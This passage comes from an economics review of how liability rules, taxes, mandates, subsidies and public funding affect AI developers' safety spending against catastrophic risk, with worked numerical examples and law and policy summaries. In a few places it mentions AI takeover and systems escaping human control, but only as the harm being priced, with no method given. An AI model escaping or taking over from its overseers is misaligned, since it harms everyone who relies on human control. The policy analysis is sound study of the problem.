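Friedman proposes that if a company can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest. Safer companies would owe less, under a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American regulators use a similar method to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. In the simplest version, the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so that company can't pass on costs it could have paid.

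This brings in more money, but not nearly enough for the largest disasters. Five companies worth $1.75 trillion each could pay $8.75 trillion, about 0.26% of the $3.4 quadrillion in the illustration. According to Weil's summary, joint liability in general would probably raise the largest payable claim by less than a factor of ten.

The company responsible still loses only its own $1.75 trillion, so the rule deters it mainly by giving its rivals a strong reason to stop risky releases. If it planned a release with a 1% risk, the other four would together expect to lose $70 billion. Friedman expects companies to watch each other, share safety tools, agree on common standards and set up joint insurance funds with lower premiums for safer members. Such agreements might need an exemption from competition law.

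In a race, however, the rule could weaken deterrence. In Tan's model, a loss that both rivals suffer doesn't discourage either from deploying first, while a liability that only the leader pays does. Suppose two companies worth $1.75 trillion each are racing, and the first to deploy takes a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves courts working but does more harm than both companies together can pay for. Under ordinary liability, going first costs a company $175 billion in expected damages, and a company that holds back pays nothing. If rivals share the bill, a catastrophe costs each of them everything no matter which one deployed, so a company that expects its rival to go ahead saves nothing by holding back. The proposal therefore depends on rivals being able to stop each other, and Friedman doesn't show that they could.

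### Which safety research liability rewards

When a company can't pay for the worst harm, a court could charge it more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua examine this idea in a 2026 article in *The Economic Journal*. An earlier version, *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, gives self-driving cars as an example. The AI can cause ordinary accidents, but it also carries an extreme risk of harm too large for full liability to be practical. Chen and Hua find that charging more for ordinary accidents can stop companies from giving the AI too much autonomy, and that it can raise social welfare even if companies then do less research and development.

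Suppose a company's self-driving system causes $100 million of ordinary harm a year and creates an extreme risk with an expected cost of $50 million, for which nobody could collect damages. If courts charge the company $1.50 for every dollar of ordinary harm, it pays $150 million, the full social cost. Now suppose the company is considering three research projects that cost $10 million each.

| Effect of the project | Benefit to society | Saving to the company |
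|---|---|---|
| Cuts both kinds of harm by 20% | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cuts only the extreme risk by 40% | $20 million | Nothing |
| Cuts only ordinary accidents by 8% | $8 million | $12 million |

The company rightly funds the project that reduces both harms. It rejects the one aimed at the extreme risk, although the benefit to society would be twice the cost, and funds the one aimed at ordinary accidents, which isn't worth its cost. Chen and Hua likewise find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of research that reduces an AI's general risk. But when research can target the extreme risk separately, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulations that limit that risk can do better. If preventing an AI takeover requires different research from preventing everyday errors, this result favours direct rules for takeover prevention.

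Penalties can also discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its product is. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can divert resources from developing a product to investigating its harm. Any harm it discovers becomes public. Once the product is on sale, a regulator can fine the firm for proven harm and may be able to ban the product without proof.

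In a model by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm has no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful when the expected harm is moderate or large. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows the product even though its harm is unknown, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the firm investigates, but the fine for proven harm then takes all the profit. Encouraging the firm to investigate requires fines or bans that would otherwise be inefficient, such as lower fines when the expected harm is large. The model covers products that can't easily be changed once the harm is known, such as asbestos. An AI developer that can fix a fault has more reason to look for it.

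### When a tax makes market power worse

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue against taxing AI to protect workers. A company with few competitors already restricts the use of its AI by pricing it above cost, which gives workers some protection at consumers' expense. A tax would raise prices further and do little more for workers.

Suppose an AI service costs $10 to provide and a monopolist maximizes profit by charging twice its cost, or $20. Someone who values the service at $19 doesn't buy it, although providing it would create $9 of value. A tax of $1 per use would raise the price to $22 and also deter people who value the service at $20 to $22, about twice what it costs to provide. In a competitive market, where the price would be $10, the same tax would deter only people who value the service at $10 to $11, so little would be lost.

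Lehr and Restrepo apply their model to 525 occupations, assuming that AI could do each one at half the cost of a human. They find that a company that cares about both profit and social welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price, because the gains from wider use far outweigh the effects on inequality. The main exception is in the short run, when a company that puts great weight on protecting workers from disruption might charge more. The case for restraint is also stronger if AI suppliers compete. Restrepo belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the paper explicitly leaves out existential risk.

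The argument still matters for harms that grow with use. If each use of the $10 service did $4 of harm to other people, its full cost would be $14, and the monopolist's $20 price would already be too high. If the harm were $15, the right price would be $25. A tax of $2.50 would produce that price, because the monopolist would raise its price by twice the tax. The usual advice to tax the full $15 would raise the price to $50.

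High prices protect much less against a catastrophe that the release itself could cause. A monopolist might sell to half as many people without making its system any less likely to escape human control. Lehr and Restrepo's objection therefore applies much more to a tax on use than to a charge for a dangerous release.

### Where the law stands

The American tax proposals that Faivre and Cen describe aim mainly to share the gains from AI, help workers or deal with the costs of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Neither tax depends on how dangerous a developer's models are. A federal tax would have a political advantage over other AI laws because Congress can pass major tax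 legislation by a simple majority.

American developers can already face negligence claims, but it is unclear how courts will apply the law to general-purpose AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* by Alex Tsalidis, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers that contributed to the AI model would be jointly liable, while unaffiliated businesses that only use it would be exempt. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

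The bill would spare victims from having to prove negligence, but it wouldn't solve the problem of harm that a company can't pay for. It doesn't require insurance, make uninvolved rivals pay, or provide punitive damages for near misses. Its default threshold of 10^26 computing operations would also exclude a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computation.

The institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by how well people could control it and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This would give developers less reason to avoid recording the risks they know about.

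Legal scholars disagree about how strict such rules should be. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes developing negligence law and adding a malfunction rule like the one for products. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that treating every failure of a safety measure as a malfunction creates a "perfection tax". Under such a rule, a developer that programs a car not to crash would be strictly liable for every crash the programming failed to prevent, however carefully it designed the system.

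Other bills would either expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The Illinois bill's definition of critical harm also includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, so it would limit liability at about the point where the Future of Life Institute's bill would make it strict.

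The European Union has extended its product liability rules to AI. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (De Boiscuillé, 2026) finds that the revised directive only partly addresses the difficulty of proving digital harms and still does too little to ensure that victims receive compensation.

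## How much safety spending the models justify

A developer can also spend money to make a system safer before releasing it. Models of this decision compare how much a developer would spend with how much a planner would, and some give the planner's spending as a share of national income.

### Why a developer spends too little

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is δ₀ without any safety spending, and that spending x lowers it to δ₀ × e^(−kx). The constant k measures how well money buys safety. A planner minimises the cost of safety plus the expected harm:

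x + δ₀ × e^(−kx) × H

Spending should rise until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens when k × δ₀ × e^(−kx) × H = 1. Solving for x gives

planner's spending = ln(kδ₀H)/k

A developer that bears only a share b of the harm replaces H with bH and spends ln(kδ₀bH)/k. The difference is

ln(1/b)/k

Suppose the $1.75 trillion company faces a 10% starting risk of a catastrophe that would do $3.4 quadrillion of harm, and every $10 billion of safety spending halves that risk. The company spends $36 billion, which lowers the risk to 0.8%. The planner spends $145 billion, or $109 billion more, and lowers the risk to about 1 in 240,000.

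The gap between the planner and the company is the same at every starting risk high enough for the company to spend anything. The company spends nothing if the starting risk is below 0.8%, but the planner would still spend about $100 billion at 0.5%.

A company's share of the gains matters much less for safety spending than for the release decision. A developer with 1% of the gains and 1% of the losses releases a system exactly when a planner would, but in this example it spends about $66 billion too little on safety before release. The formula leaves out the profit that a catastrophe would destroy, but counting the $750 billion that the $1.75 trillion company hoped to earn narrows its spending gap only from $109 billion to $104 billion.

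### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans faced a roughly 0.3% risk of dying from the virus, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

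A person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which also supports high spending on safety. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% a year of GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But people would pay this much to remove the whole risk, and safety research might remove only a little of it.

Jones's model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. Society chooses what share of GDP to spend on safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which cuts the risk to 0.75%. Jones sets γ at 2 and discounts the future at 1% a year.

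Jones calls the calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. It is still a planner's calculation, because it assumes everyone pays and their combined spending lowers the risk. One person's spending alone would barely change it.

In the baseline model, optimal safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 86.5% of simulations. It was justified in 84% when the simulations counted the welfare of one future generation the size of the present one.

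### An error of scale in the model

These results conflict with the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The error comes from mixing years with ten-year periods. Jones puts the discounted value of the life remaining when the risk arrives at about 120 years of consumption. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so this value equals about 12 periods of consumption. The calculation uses 120 instead, which makes the value of life ten times too high relative to the cost of safety.

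The table shows some results from the March 2025 version of the paper, next to an illustrative recalculation with the periods corrected. The last two rows extend the model to higher risks.

| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
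| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | not given | 15.8% |

With the correction, Jones's answer for a 1% risk applies to a 10% risk instead. About 15% of the simulations would justify spending anything at all, or about half if the risk could be as high as 10%. The finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases therefore no longer holds for a society that faces a risk of at most 2% and ignores future people. Jones's August 2025 slides give the same uncorrected results, and the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still includes the 1% conclusion.

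The corrected results of zero spending also depend on a pessimistic assumption about how much the first money spent reduces risk. In the baseline, $100 billion lowers a 1% risk only to 0.9989%. With each of 340 million American lives valued at $10 million, $100 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk to 0.997%. If it lowered the risk to 0.9%, the benefit would be 34 times the cost. The case for spending much more therefore doesn't depend on Jones's model, but it does require evidence that the next $100 billion would cut a 1% risk by at least 1/340.

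### What people actually spend

Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In the interview, Jones said the right number for safety spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In the August slides, Jones called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify.

The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which expected to give $1 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and many of the figures are estimates. They also leave out governments and the companies' own safety teams, so total spending is higher. The 2026 total is about 0.006%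 of American GDP, and $100 billion would be more than 50 times as much.

In slides on Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared AI safety spending with US spending on limiting climate change, which is roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP. Lashkari also asked whether safety spending can be separated from slower development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI is built. If the main cost of safety is delay, research budgets understate both the current cost of safety and the cost of more.

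### The asteroid comparison

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in safety, but doubts that spending on Covid or car safety predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first.

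Asteroids are a closer comparison. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that such work cut the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

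The estimate is rough because it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the United States. An illustrative calculation that leaves out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below Jones's figure.

Low spending doesn't show that people care little about preventing extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults said NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids. People may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and so may not notice when governments spend too little. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because experts disagree about how likely extinction is and nobody has a proven defense comparable to hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft.

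A government that considers only its own citizens also spends too little. If the United States bears 4% of the loss and each halving costs $10 billion, its government would spend about $46 billion less than a planner for the whole world. Other countries might spend nothing and rely on American research. Chevalier adds that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries might speed up theirs because they have more to gain from immediate growth.

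Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no special weight to the distant future. Governments' record on asteroids suggests that they don't apply this analysis to extinction risks, so showing that the spending is justified may not be enough to persuade them to fund it.

### How well money buys safety

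Every estimate of the right safety budget depends on how much risk the spending would remove. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up most consumption to remove a 10% risk, but this willingness doesn't imply that anyone knows how to remove it.

More effective research can lower the best safety budget. In the $10 billion example, if halving the risk cost $20 billion instead, the planner's budget would rise from $145 billion to about $270 billion, because each halving would cost more but still be well worth the money. The planner would give up only if safety became extremely expensive. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore want very different budgets, and the one who thinks research is more effective may want to spend less.

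The same uncertainty affects rules that require a certain level of safety by a certain date. Gan considers limiting the risk of losing control of AI to roughly 1% a month while delaying development by no more than a year. Without new safety knowledge, the most powerful system in the scenario would have 57 times the permitted risk, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if safety research uses all of the laboratory's computing power, which adds up to about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

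### When growth pays for safety

As people get richer, they value their lives more and an additional dollar less, so economic growth may increase safety spending. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this effect to argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction.

In one model, technology allows more consumption but also creates danger every year it exists. A planner decides what fraction of the possible consumption to give up for safety. In a numerical example, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk if people spend nothing on safety. But if people keep consumption unchanged and spend all the extra income on safety, the yearly risk falls by half.

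At first people are poor and the danger is small, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, more consumption stays so appealing that the yearly risk never falls fast enough.

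In the example, γ is 1.5, and the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The jump raises the yearly risk immediately, but humanity skips ten dangerous years and reaches the safer period sooner.

This result depends on policy responding to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case where safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. If technology grows slowly, the yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving. But if technology speeds up enough, the danger grows faster than the safety measures improve, and catastrophe becomes certain.

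Private decisions would also weaken the effect. If the people choosing safety measures in the 65% example paid the full cost but counted only half of the loss from extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall to roughly 50%. If they counted only 0.05% of the loss, like the $1.75 trillion company, the yearly risk would keep rising for more than two centuries, and catastrophe would almost certainly happen before greater wealth made them careful enough to prevent it.

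The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from introducing new technology rather than living with it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. If doing many at once makes each more dangerous, for example because researchers have less time to learn from one before starting the next, speed can increase the total. With good policy, acceleration lowers this kind of risk under a wider range of conditions, partly because one safety measure, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, can sometimes protect against several experiments at once.

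In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if rapid experimentation is especially dangerous.

The main result concerns progress across all technologies, including those that make people safer, so it doesn't support speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that it isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. The model has a single decision-maker. A reader's comment on the forum page for the 2020 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cites Carl Shulman's objection that treating safety policy as one worldwide choice leaves out rivalry between countries. If developers cut safety to win a race, greater wealth may not lead them to spend more on safety.

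### Mandates, public money and tax credits

A government could close the spending gap by requiring companies to spend more. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which frontier laboratories would use at least 25% of their computing power for published safety research and 70% for customers, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models. Inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing and decide what counts as safety research. Such a rule makes the pace of development predictable, but the risk still depends on how productive the research is. If the government limited the risk instead, the pace would depend on that productivity.

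*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, because the company may leave safety work to them.

Public funding avoids the need to police company budgets, but it can replace private spending. In the $10 billion example, the company wants total safety spending of $36 billion. If the government provides the first $36 billion and that research is as useful as the company's own, the company stops paying and the risk stays at 0.8%. To reach the planner's level, the government must provide the full $145 billion, not the missing $109 billion. Funding research that companies wouldn't do themselves reduces this problem.

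A tax credit closes the gap between the company's choice and the planner's only if the government refunds a fraction 1 − b of safety spending, which is 99.95% in the example. The table shows the effect of smaller credits.

| Share of safety spending refunded | Company's total safety spending | Cost to the government | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 billion | 0 | 0.8% |
| 50% | $46 billion | $23 billion | 0.4% |
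| 90% | $69 billion | $62 billion | 0.08% |
| 99.95% | about $145 billion | about $145 billion | about 1 in 240,000 |

The 50% credit costs the government $23 billion but raises safety spending by only $10 billion, because the government also pays for half of what the company would have spent anyway. The credit can still be worth its cost, since halving a 0.8% risk prevents about $14 trillion of expected harm. Larger credits give companies more reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

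Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, conclude that rewards are a safer choice than penalties when nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology is. They modelled a race in which developers can take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. When the danger is low, skipping them can be better for everyone, and strong punishment then blocks useful innovation.

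### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also lower the price of computing power, which developers need both to test their systems and to make them stronger. The effect on safety depends on which use grows faster.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide computing power between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if improving performance adds to this difficulty faster than safety research can overcome it.

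Suppose the risk of an unsafe outcome is 10%, and developers then quadruple the computing power they use for both safety and performance. In one illustrative case based on the paper's equations, the extra performance makes safety much harder to achieve, and the risk rises to 18%. In another, the extra performance makes safety only a little harder, and the risk falls to 7%. A general subsidy for computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk.

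A very large subsidy to one developer works better in the model. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can put its subsidized computing power into safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that the developer cares about avoiding a disaster and wants performance only to win. A company that also earns more from a stronger system would keep improving it.

Smaller subsidies reduce risk less reliably. If performance makes safety considerably harder, helping a weaker developer catch up can increase the pressure to cut corners, so subsidising the more productive one is often safer. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping the developer who thinks safety is harder can increase the risk when its rival thinks safety is only slightly easier. It is reliably better to help the more worried developer only when its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner's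 system can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and they don't prove that the results hold for all of them.

### When rivals use up the safety gain

Even successful safety research may not lower the risk, because companies may respond by building more powerful systems, as rival states can in a model by Stafford and colleagues. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which the risk can return to its level before a safety breakthrough. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may go a little faster, for example. Competition gives AI companies an additional reason to take more risk when safety improves.

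The gain can disappear completely, as in this simple model made for illustration. Two companies compete for a prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. A system's risk of disaster is proportional to its performance, and a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. Each company does best to accept a one-in-three risk. If a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, a one-in-three risk is still best for each company, so both double their performance.

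The offset ends when companies can't make their systems any more powerful. The next table assumes a maximum performance of 100.

| Risk at a given performance, compared with the start | Performance chosen | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 25 | 33% |
| Half | 50 | 33% |
| A quarter | 100 | 33% |
| An eighth | 100 | 17% |
| A sixteenth | 100 | 8% |

The first two improvements bring better AI at the same risk, which is still a benefit. Only later improvements make anyone safer. According to Modeling Cooperation, small safety gains may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. Somewhat more careful companies can use the gain to improve performance instead. Safety research might also raise the maximum performance, in which case companies would use part of the later gains for performance too.

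In most versions of Trager's model, risk compensation cancels part or all of the gain. It can also increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this unlikely in practice because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

The amount a government can justify spending on safety research depends on how much the risk falls after companies have responded. If rivals offset half of every safety improvement by raising performance, the research has to be twice as productive to justify the same budget. Limiting performance can restore the full benefit. In the illustrative model, if a rule kept both companies at their original performance of 25, the first breakthrough would lower the risk from 33% to 17%.
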